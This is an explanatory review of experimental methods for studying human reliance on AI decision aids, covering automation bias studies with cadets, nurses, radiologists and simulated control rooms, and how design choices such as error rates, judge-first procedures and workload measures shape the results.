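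That stronger claim would fail the test set by Hullman and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the reanalysis, because she lacked the information needed to find the best response. Researchers can provide this information by letting people study past cases. In Hullman and colleagues' example, people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. They first see the AI's predictions for past flights and what actually happened, so they can estimate how reliable a prediction of "delayed" is.

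Experimenters should use the same scoring rule to reward participants and to evaluate them. If an experiment pays a fixed sum for each correct answer, but the analysis counts a missed danger as ten times worse than a false alarm, people who maximise their pay will look reckless.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

RAIR and RSR require participants to give an initial answer before seeing the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. In many real systems, operators see the advice first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a program that assesses the risk of reoffending among prisoners in Catalonia. Officials see its assessment and then confirm or modify it.

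The first experiment had 150 lay participants from Spain. Each judged three criminal cases using seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. In one group, 74 participants gave their own judgement (high, medium or low) and then confirmed or modified the AI's rating. The other 76 did these steps in the reverse order.

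| Third case, AI wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in their own judgement | 66% | 37% |
| Correct when confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |
| Accepted the AI's rating | 14% | 20% |

The large difference in the first row is between people who had not yet seen the wrong rating and people who had. It is good evidence that the rating affected judgement, but it does not show that judging first protects the final decision. After the judge-first group saw the rating, its correct answers fell from 49 to 32, and its remaining advantage over the other group was not statistically significant (p = 0.256).

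Few people adopted the AI's answer outright. In the judge-first group only 10 did, and the other 32 who were wrong chose "medium". A researcher who counted only acceptances would have missed most of the errors. Early advice helped when it was right. Of those who saw the AI's answer first, 63% judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged first.

Agudo and colleagues then ran a preregistered follow-up with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries. Participants judged nine cases, three of them with wrong AI ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI rated guilt as likely, the average judgement rose from 18 before participants saw the rating to 28 afterwards. The advantage of seeing correct ratings first was no longer significant. With the AI's rating on the screen, 31% of the judge-first group and 30% of the others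 judged all three cases with wrong ratings correctly.

Participants did not know how accurate the AI was, because officials who use such systems usually do not know either. That makes the experiment more realistic but harder to interpret. People may have good reason to become less certain when a source of unknown quality disagrees with them, so the move towards "medium" is not clearly a bias by Hullman and colleagues' test.

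The other evidence on judging cases before seeing the advice is mixed. Agudo and colleagues cite two experiments in which it improved accuracy, one on food choices and one on defendants awaiting trial, while the Fogliato experiment found no clear gain. An initial judgement is very useful for measurement, but adding one changes the procedure under study. If the real system shows its advice at once, researchers can randomly assign participants to see the advice at once, judge first, or work without the AI. The unaided group shows how often people would have been right on each case without advice, but not which aided participants changed their minds.

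### Trust ratings and behaviour

Questionnaires are easier to run than any of these designs, and 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments included ratings, such as trust, confidence or mental demand. He et al. treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. An operator may distrust a program and still follow its advice because she has no time to check, or trust it and overrule it in a case she knows well.

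People's ratings of their trust in an AI are related to how often they follow its advice, but not closely enough for one measure to replace the other. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated how much they trusted an AI and intended to rely on it. These ratings correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = 0.425, accounting for about 18% of the variation between people. The ratings accounted for about 7% of the variation in use of the AI's explanations. Even if ratings perfectly predicted how often people follow advice, they would not measure whether people follow it correctly.

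Behavioural scores do not show why someone overruled the AI. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they predicted incomes and classified biographies. Some participants overrode the AI because they already felt sure of a different answer. Others saw that its explanation relied on an irrelevant detail, or recognised a kind of case they expected it to handle badly. Two people with the same RSR may therefore have overruled the AI for different reasons, and a new display might help only one of them. Thinking aloud may make people more attentive, so the method is better for finding reasons than for estimating how common they are.

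### How people with AI perform on average

The participant in the invented example outperformed the AI, which is not the usual result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) conducted a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They distinguished augmentation, in which a person does better with an AI than alone, from synergy, in which the combination beats both the person and the AI alone. On average, they found augmentation but no synergy. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The second comparison uses the same standard as Guo and colleagues' rational baseline.

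The 2024 result is now partly out of date, because most of the systems it covered were traditional AI rather than generative. About 9% of its results came from tasks in which people created something, such as a text, and the great majority came from decisions. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same team, is an automated meta-analysis that can update itself as new studies appear. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The 2024 figure for this shortfall, 0.23, lies within that interval, so the new figure is weak evidence that the shortfall has grown.

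Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the estimate of synergy comes from a small and possibly unusual part of the research. The results also vary widely, and *AutoAnalysis* attributes about 94% of the variation in synergy to real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The average shortfall of 0.35 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular operator and aid.

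## Changing the participants and the AI's error rate

Researchers can save a great deal of money and time by recruiting novices and making the AI err often, but the results may not apply to a trained operator with a good aid. Researchers can partly test whether they apply by giving the same task to different groups of people, or by giving the same people both good and bad advice.

### Cadets and the public on the same task

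Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave a target-identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with members of the public who had done the same task earlier. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten aircraft under time pressure. In most rounds they then received advice and could keep or change their answer.

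The researchers randomly varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that source had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether the advice was right. This produced eight kinds of advice, four of them wrong, and participants in a ninth condition received no advice. The advice was therefore right about half the time, although participants did not know this.

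The cadets took part in May 2025. All were enrolled in a compulsory international relations course, and 45% of those invited completed the survey. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, Kahn and colleagues kept only the 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

They looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI's advice was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of cadets' answers changed to match it (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2% of the public's (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes towards AI. An army that used the public as stand-ins for cadets would have overestimated the cadets' rate of switching to wrong answers by a factor of about two.

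A study of the public alone might also have missed what makes advice persuasive. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the source was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training. For the matched public, the rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of justified confidence. The cadets responded sensibly to what the researchers had told them, but favouring the well-tested source did not make their answers more accurate, because both sources were wrong equally often.

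Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the difference between the groups, though they say they cannot prove it. They did not randomly assign participants to the groups. The West Point cadets knew more about AI, were more likely to study science or engineering, were less likely to be women (28% against 57%) and took the survey three years later than the other group.

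The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds they were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. A person who is guessing loses almost no accuracy by switching to advice that is right half the time, so the public's switches did little harm and may not have been mistakes. The cadets stood to lose more accuracy by switching and had better grounds for keeping their answers. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this difference, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

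The experiment may not show whether the cadets were better at telling good advice from bad or just less willing to change any answer. Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds, which would count against the second explanation. However, the counts behind these figures look wrong. The researchers say that they analysed rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets classified 1,180 aircraft in the easier rounds and had AI advice for about 44% of them, or roughly 520. The advice was right about half the time, so it should have contradicted the cadets in only about 260 rounds, but the analysis includes 516. Many of the people counted as rejecting right advice had probably agreed with it from the start. If so, the similar rejection rates do not rule out that the cadets were only harder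 to persuade.

The task also measured only commission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The cadets were stand-ins for serving officers, and Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers.

### Nurses with helpful and misleading predictions

A study in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 varied the quality of the AI's help much more deliberately. Dane Morey and colleagues at Ohio State University recruited 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. In the researchers' own account, AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), each participant reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care and rated from 1 to 10 how concerned they were about the patient. They worked with four versions of an early-warning tool:

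- no AI help
- a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- the patient's vital signs, with AI annotations marking the relevant data
- both the percentage and the annotations

Good performance meant high concern for patients who turned out to be emergencies and low concern for the others. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

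A fall of more than 100% is possible because the measure is how well participants separated the two kinds of patient. Suppose that without AI they give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. An improvement of 53% to 67% would widen the gap to between 4.6 and 5 points. A fall of 96% would almost close it, and a fall of 120% would reverse it, meaning participants worried slightly more about the patients who were safe.

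Adding annotations to the percentage made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Ohio State University reported that performance collapsed even when the explanatory data did not support the wrong prediction, so participants followed the prediction despite the evidence in front of them. The algorithm also did badly on some cases that people without AI found easy. Its misleading predictions cancelled out the participants' strengths, although in principle a person and an AI with different weaknesses can correct each other.

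Morey and colleagues use these results to argue against judging a tool by average performance alone, because frequent small gains can hide rare disasters. The midpoints of their two ranges are a gain of 60% on the cases where the AI is most accurate and a loss of 108% where it is most misleading. In a mixture of only these two kinds of case, the average effect would be positive as long as fewer than about 36% were misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average could therefore approve a tool that left nurses unable to recognise an emergency in a third of cases.

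Joint Activity Testing involves testing people and AI together on cases where the AI excels, struggles and fails, and reporting the results for each kind of case separately. Separate results expose the worst cases. They also help hospitals where the mix of good and bad advice differs from the experiment's. The experiment's overall average would not apply there, but a hospital can use the separate results to estimate an average for its own mix, provided that its nurses respond to each kind of advice as the participants did.

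Separate results are not enough to decide whether to adopt a tool, though, because that decision also depends on how often the AI is misleading and how serious each kind of mistake is. Ten cases are also a small sample of situations, so only a few can be at the misleading end, and something peculiar to those patients may have contributed to the result.

*AI Frontiers* calls its participants "nurses" and "human experts", but 97% of them were students. A dozen licensed nurses are too few to show whether professionals behave differently from students. If each nurse judged one misleading case and six got it wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 21% to 79%.

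### Radiologists with different amounts of experience

A mammography study provides a better comparison between levels of experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting mammogram findings. A suggested rating, supposedly from an AI, appeared beside each image. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning by Sánchez (2026), 27 radiologists took part and the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. As with the Mars experiment, newer models do not make the result obsolete.

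A smaller experiment from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. Every reader assessed every scan both with and without the AI. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that did not exist. The last two columns of the table cover these scans.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms: accuracy with right advice | Mammograms: accuracy with wrong advice | Brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable with false AI findings |
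|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. But nobody read the images without AI, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 images may have been difficult to rate anyway. It is also unclear whether experience helped because the very experienced radiologists were more sceptical of the advice or because they were better at reading mammograms. Radiologists with different levels of experience scored similarly when the advice was right, but this doesn't settle the question, because correct advice can bring a weak reader up to the level of a strong one.

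The aneurysm experiment separates these explanations. Without AI, the three groups rated 19, 18 and 19 out of 30 readings of these scans as unremarkable. When the AI reported false findings, the inexperienced readers fell to 7 and the moderately experienced to 14, while the very experienced stayed at 19. The groups read these scans about equally well alone, so the difference lies in how they handled the advice. But each group had only three readers, so one unusually sceptical expert could account for much of the difference.

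Accuracy scores don't show whether a radiologist who missed a cancer failed to look or looked and deferred to the AI. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023) reported that Dratsch's team planned to use eye-tracking to study how radiologists make decisions with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that measured where radiologists looked. When the AI wrongly cleared an image that contained a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at those cases less often and for less time. This suggests that some of them searched less carefully after the AI found nothing, rather than seeing the cancer and deferring to the AI.

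### Why experimenters make errors common

Radiologists reading Dratsch and colleagues' main set of images received wrong advice 30% of the time. If a real system were wrong in 1% of cases, each radiologist would have to read about 1,200 images to encounter the same number of errors, 12, which would take 40 hours at two minutes an image. The 27 radiologists would together read 32,400 images instead of 1,080. If each radiologist instead read 100 images with one error, the researchers would need 324 radiologists to collect the same number of responses to wrong advice.

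Experiments on screening have the same problem with how common the disease is. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden that Sánchez reviews, standard reading found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer, a rate about 100 times as high, to study how both this higher rate and AI affect radiologists. Radiologists in the study read the images first without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. Their readings could be compared with the original assessments from routine screening, where cancer was rare. This comparison is useful but imperfect, because the radiologists who made the original assessments also knew that their decisions would affect a patient.

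Weighting the results to match the true frequency of errors can change them considerably. With wrong advice in 30% of cases, the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study would average about 62% of cases correct and the very experienced about 71%. If only 1% of cases had wrong advice, the averages would be about 79% and 82%. The gap shrinks from about ten points to three because experience matters most when the advice is wrong, which now happens rarely.

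The weighting still does not account for the effect of frequent errors on people's opinion of the aid. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An experiment with many errors may therefore underestimate how readily operators follow a rare error, especially the first one after a long period of reliable use. It may also underestimate the aid's benefit if people who receive a lot of bad advice start rejecting good advice too.

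The first of these problems has little effect on the weighted average. If the inexperienced radiologists were wrong every time the AI was wrong, their average at a 1% error rate would fall only from 79.1% to 78.9%. But the estimate that they are right 19.8% of the time when the advice is wrong could be far too high for a reliable AI, and that is the figure that matters to a patient whose scan the AI has misread.

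One partial remedy is to analyse each participant's response to the first wrong suggestion separately, since it is less affected than later responses by suspicion caused by earlier errors. With 27 radiologists, this gives only 27 observations. Another remedy is to randomly assign participants to different error rates, such as 5%, 15% and 30%. If people follow wrong advice more often as it becomes rarer, the trend gives some idea of what would happen at 1%, although extrapolating that far is risky.

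People can also perform poorly when the AI is wrong and still do better overall with it than without it. In MASAI, which randomised about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Radiologists in the trial may still have missed cancers that the AI overlooked, so this result is compatible with the laboratory findings. But a laboratory estimate of harm from wrong advice is not, by itself, enough reason for a screening programme to reject AI.

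### Where the errors fall

Researchers who script an AI's errors must also decide which cases to put them in. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) compared two approaches in a simulated ship-navigation task. Psychology students turned left or right to avoid another vessel, with recommendations from a decision aid called Caskade, and received a score after every trial.

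In the first experiment, with 72 students, Caskade recommended the wrong turn in 4 of 32 trials, making it 87.5% reliable. Pharmer and colleagues say they chose this rate "somewhat arbitrarily". They wanted an aid good enough that students would not ignore it but imperfect enough to avoid over-reliance, so they chose the error rate to influence the behaviour under study.

In the second experiment, with 56 students, Caskade was wrong in 8 of 32 trials. Its errors were more common on harder problems, where a left turn and a right turn were almost equally safe. Pharmer and colleagues consider this pattern realistic because rough seas or inaccurate sensor readings are most likely to cause a mistake when the options are close.

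| Difficulty | Trials | Wrong recommendations | Students followed Caskade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 11 | 27% | 73.4% |
| High | 12 | 41% | 64.3% |

The students depended on the aid less when a problem was hard, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Pharmer and colleagues infer that the students learned from the scores where Caskade was unreliable, and suggest that they may also have overestimated their own ability. The students followed 75.3% of right recommendations and 56.6% of wrong ones. If they had responded only to the difficulty of the problem, these figures would have been roughly 73% and 68%, so they seem to have recognised some individual errors as well. Their caution also made them less likely to follow right recommendations on hard problems than on medium ones.

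Tying errors to difficulty makes the task more realistic but its results harder to explain. Students may have followed Caskade less on hard problems because it made more errors on them, or because hard problems differ in some other way. To find out, researchers could give a second group a version of Caskade that makes the same number of errors, spread evenly across easy and hard problems.

Half the students also saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation, but seeing it had no significant effect on how often they followed the recommendations. This is a weak test of whether confidence ratings help, because the displayed confidence ranged only from 65% to 80%, while Caskade's accuracy ranged from 59% on hard problems to 100% on easy ones. A student who took the ratings literally would have thought the recommendations on easy problems much less trustworthy than they were.

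Not every real system makes its errors on the cases people find hard. In the nursing study, the algorithm struggled with some cases that people found easy. An operator who has learned to be wary on difficult cases would be unprepared for such errors. Researchers who want realistic errors can run an actual system on past cases and select from its mistakes. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a commercial system, so they did not need to script errors.

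### What carries over from novices to professionals

An experiment with students or the public is usually a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. Wrong advice drew some cadets and some members of the public away from right answers, but the rate among cadets was less than half that among the public. In the mammography experiment, all three groups did worse on the images with wrong advice, by 37 to 60 percentage points. The direction is likely to be the same across groups because almost anyone gives some weight to advice from a source that seems competent. The size varies because that weight depends on what else the person knows, and professionals and novices differ in what they know.

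The effect can disappear when people have enough expertise. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm experiment showed no change with false findings, perhaps because they could inspect the marked artery and recognise a harmless variation. Experience may protect people less when the evidence is ambiguous or when the AI's mistake gives them nothing specific to check. This would help explain why experience made a difference in both imaging experiments, while Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

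Training in AI does not reliably substitute for knowledge of the task. One trial that Sánchez reviews found that wrong advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. This result weakens the suggestion that the cadets did better because of what West Point teaches about AI, and fits better with the simpler explanation that they could tell the aircraft apart.

Novices are still useful for comparing designs. If students are twice as easy to mislead as professionals with every version of a display, an experiment with students will still identify the best version. The comparison fails when professionals respond to something that novices ignore, as the cadets did with information about how well the source had been tested. Researchers can guard against this by screening many versions with students and then testing the best few with professionals, whose limited time should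 go mainly to cases where the AI is wrong. A hospital or army that needs to know how many errors to expect would have to observe its own staff at work, where they have more practice and more to lose than in an experiment.

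## One operator in a simulated control room

A control-room operator has to keep a process running while she decides whether to believe the aid, and a bad decision changes the situation she must then manage. Classifying aircraft or mammograms doesn't place these demands on participants, because they finish one case before seeing the next. Microworlds simulate these demands in the laboratory. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a microworld to follow engineering students as they worked without an aid, received one, encountered its first mistake and then worked without it again.

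### A space capsule with hidden gauges

The microworld, AutoCAMS 2.0, simulates the life-support system of a remote space capsule. It keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until something breaks. Nine faults can occur in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies, including a leaking valve, a blocked valve and a defective sensor. Without an aid, the operator handles a fault in four steps:

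1. A master alarm lights up and a clock starts.
2. She works out the cause from tank levels, flow readings and history graphs. Each one stays hidden until she clicks on it, and disappears again after ten seconds.
3. She chooses a repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which she controls the affected subsystem by hand.
4. If she chose correctly, the alarm turns green. Otherwise it stays red, and she must keep controlling the subsystem by hand until she finds the right repair.

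As secondary tasks, she records the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicks on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

The hidden gauges let the researchers measure checking, because every click records what the operator looked at before she acted. Most faults require two to four readings to identify, and the most complex ones also require her to intervene in the system and see how it responds. Manzey and colleagues worked out the necessary steps for each fault in advance, so they could calculate what share of those steps each student completed. The Mars experiment could not measure this, since its participants had no choice about which screens to view. Checking takes a click in AutoCAMS but may take only a glance in a real control room, so the amount of checking may differ between the two.

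### Three degrees of automation

An aid's degree of automation is how much of the work it takes over, from gathering information to carrying out an action. The students worked with one of three versions of an aid called AFIRA:

- The diagnosis aid names the fault and leaves the rest to the operator.
- The action-list aid also lists what to do about it.
- The execution aid also carries out the whole list once the operator confirms.

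The 56 students, who had never used the microworld, attended two sessions of four and a half hours each. On the first day they learned to identify and manage every fault, and all passed a test. On the second day the researchers randomly assigned 14 to each aid and 14 to a manual group. They told the aided students that AFIRA was highly but not perfectly reliable and instructed them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

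The experiment then ran for five blocks of 40 minutes, with six matched faults in each. Everyone worked manually in block 1. The aided groups had AFIRA in blocks 2 to 4 and lost it in block 5. Block 4 also had a seventh fault, which AFIRA misdiagnosed.

| | Manual group | Diagnosis aid | Action-list aid | Execution aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first repair order, block 1 | 87% | 86% | 81% | 86% |
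| Correct first repair order, blocks 2–4 | 91% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Wrong repair order for the seventh fault | 1 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

The second row leaves out the seventh fault. In those blocks, students with the execution aid averaged 20.9 seconds to order the right repair, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two aided groups. All three aids gave the same diagnosis at the same moment, so the students with the execution aid must have accepted it sooner. They also kept oxygen closer to its target, though this was partly because their aid did the controlling.

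On average, the aided students completed 93.5% of the necessary checks. The figure fell from 97.6% for the simplest faults to 91.1% for the most complex, where students with the execution aid tended to skip the test interventions. In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues with essentially the same task, participants with the most automated aid spent more time checking. But that aid acted by itself after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it, so confirming quickly saved no time. The comparison, which is possible only because both teams used the same microworld, suggests that people check less when skipping a check lets them finish sooner.

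### Taking the aid away

Block 5 tested whether the students could still do the work themselves. Their diagnoses were as accurate as in block 1 and somewhat faster, probably because of practice. The only sign of lost skill was in controlling oxygen by hand. Students who had used the diagnosis or action-list aid did this much better than in block 1, while those who had used the execution aid did it slightly worse. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05) when Manzey and colleagues combined the first two groups, but they call the evidence weak.

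It may also be evidence of missed practice rather than lost skill. During blocks 2 to 4, the execution aid controlled the system through 18 faults that the other students handled themselves. The group with the aid declined slightly while the others improved a lot, as one would expect if the first group had stopped learning. The difference matters to an employer because experienced operators have little left to learn but may have a lot of skill to lose, and two hours with an aid cannot show how much they would forget in a year. Manzey and colleagues warn that laboratory studies may underestimate the problem.

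The manual group makes this a better test than a before-and-after comparison. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, comparing people who have just lost the aid with people who never had it measures the skilling effect. The design also measures the immediate effect, in block 2, and the global effect, in block 4. It cannot isolate habituation, because nobody received the aid for the first time in a later block.

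### The first wrong diagnosis

AFIRA correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row, not counting practice, before it misdiagnosed one. Eighteen of the 42 aided students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students in the manual group misdiagnosed the same fault, so the fault was not especially hard, and the aid almost certainly caused most of the errors.

The result is also strong evidence of bias under the standard set by Hullman and colleagues, because the students knew the aid could fail and knew how to check it, and the gauges unambiguously contradicted its diagnosis.

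Manzey and colleagues conclude that these errors occurred regardless of the degree of automation, but groups of 14 people are too small to support so firm a claim. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 16% to 61% with the execution aid and from about 27% to 73% with the action-list aid, so either aid could have a much higher error rate than the other. Manzey and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments, one with pilots facing icing and one on military command decisions, in which wrong advice did more damage when the aid recommended an action than when it only supplied information.

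Larger groups would take a lot of participants' time because each person can experience a first failure only once. The 56 students spent about 504 hours in total, which produced 42 observations of a first failure.

According to the click records, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every gauge they needed to detect the mistake. Students who caught it spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than when the aid had been right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the gauges without taking in what they showed. But a student who noticed the contradiction and quickly dismissed it could have produced the same times.

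### Stopping the simulation to ask

The researchers ran a second experiment to try to settle this. Another 88 engineering students used only the execution aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. The researchers then asked the student what the aid had proposed, which gauges the student had checked and how the critical readings related to one another.

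They also varied the students' experience of the aid. Half the students received 5 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and half received 20. Some students in each half also received a wrong diagnosis at the start.

| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
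| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

Seeing the aid fail once seems to have made students less likely to err when it failed again. Manzey and colleagues report p < 0.03 for this effect, but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.05. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students' errors more common. This result is weak evidence about real work, where a good aid may run for months between mistakes.

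Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped a necessary check. The other five had opened every gauge they needed, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been low. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, and that student could not clearly say why. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, just four had similar memory gaps.

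This supports the idea of looking without seeing, but the evidence comes from four people, whose memories may have changed after the decision. The aid's diagnosis implied a normal nitrogen flow, so a student who had accepted it could have later remembered the reading as normal. Asking students about the reading before they decided would avoid this problem, but it would create a worse one by alerting them that something was wrong.

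An early failure also affected trust and checking differently. Students who had seen one rated their trust in the aid much lower, and their ratings took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They kept checking throughout, completing 97.4% of the necessary steps, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure. A researcher who had collected only trust ratings would have thought the lesson had worn off. Manzey and colleagues suggest letting operators experience failures during training, which seems sensible, although the experiment followed the benefit for only two hours.

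The size of the problem is uncertain. Students with the execution aid followed its first mistake in 36% of cases in the first experiment and 20% in the second. In two earlier studies by the same laboratory, the rates were 21% and 75%. The rates vary widely even though the tasks were similar, which is a good reason not to treat any of them as the rate for operators in general.

### Four configurations of a chemical plant

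The Politecnico di Torino used a larger simulation. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe a formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms and three screens. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few members of staff. They had an hour of training and then an hour to deal with three emergencies. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23, each with one more form of support than the last:

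| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all the same colour | on paper | no |
| 2 | coloured by priority | on paper | no |
| 3 | coloured by priority | on screen | no |
| 4 | coloured by priority | on screen | yes |

The AI combined a Bayesian network, which estimates the probable causes of a fault, with reinforcement learning, which finds good actions by trial and error. According to *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), it displayed the root cause of a predicted failure, even before the alarm sounded, along with a condensed version of the procedure.

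This stepwise design suits a company that plans to modernise one step at a time. It is less efficient than the Mars experiment's factorial design, because the effect of each step is estimated from only two groups, about 44 people in total. It also cannot show whether the AI would help in a plant that still had paper procedures and uncoloured alarms.

In the first two emergencies, the operator had to restore the pressure in a methanol tank. In the third, a temperature controller failed, alarms flooded the screen and she had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues analysed the records of 87 participants. Colouring the alarms by priority did not significantly change the error rate in the two easier emergencies, but it reduced errors during the alarm flood (p = 0.034).

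That pattern makes sense, because priorities matter most when there are many alarms to choose from. But it comes from a table of 31 tests comparing groups 1 and 2. Seven of them had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce one or two. Another of the seven, on how accurately participants set the controls, favoured the group without coloured alarms. That result is hard to interpret because the researchers replaced six missing accuracy values with zero, which is a perfect score on their squared-error measure.

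Moving the procedures from paper to a screen changed less. Participants with on-screen procedures responded faster in the first emergency (p = 0.029) and acknowledged fewer alarms in the third. In the second, fewer of them performed poorly, but fewer also reached the highest performance category.

Not all participants in group 4 used the AI. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they were running out of time. Several did not notice its suggestions at first. Others tried to follow the AI and the full procedure together, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI.

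Because people used the AI selectively, comparing group 4 with group 3 shows the effect of offering people this AI, not the effect of following it. Comparing users with non-users within group 4 would be misleading, because people who consult an aid when they are short of time are already in trouble. The AI could appear to cause failures even if it was helping people avoid them.

### Measuring workload

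Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, participants rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they performed. Manzey and colleagues averaged the six ratings and found that workload fell in every group during blocks 2 to 4, most with the execution aid. Because the average covers a whole block, it can hide a minute of overload. Operators may also report low workload because they never noticed a problem.

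Secondary tasks measure workload through behaviour. If the main task takes up most of an operator's attention, she has less to spare for the secondary one and does it worse. In AutoCAMS, students with the execution aid immediately got better at recording carbon dioxide on time, while those with the other aids improved more slowly. None of the aids had a significant effect on how fast students clicked on the icon. A researcher who had used only the icon task might have concluded that the aids freed no attention.

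Researchers can record heart rate and brain activity continuously without giving the operator anything extra to do. But heart-rate measures also respond to emotion and fatigue, according to *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US Army. An operator's pulse may rise because the work is demanding or because the alarms frighten her.

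### Measuring situation awareness

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask the operator about all three. This tests what the operator actually knows, but it depends on memory and interrupts the work. Manzey and colleagues used a similar method in their second experiment, but stopped the simulation only after the student had made the decision, so that the interruption would not disturb it.

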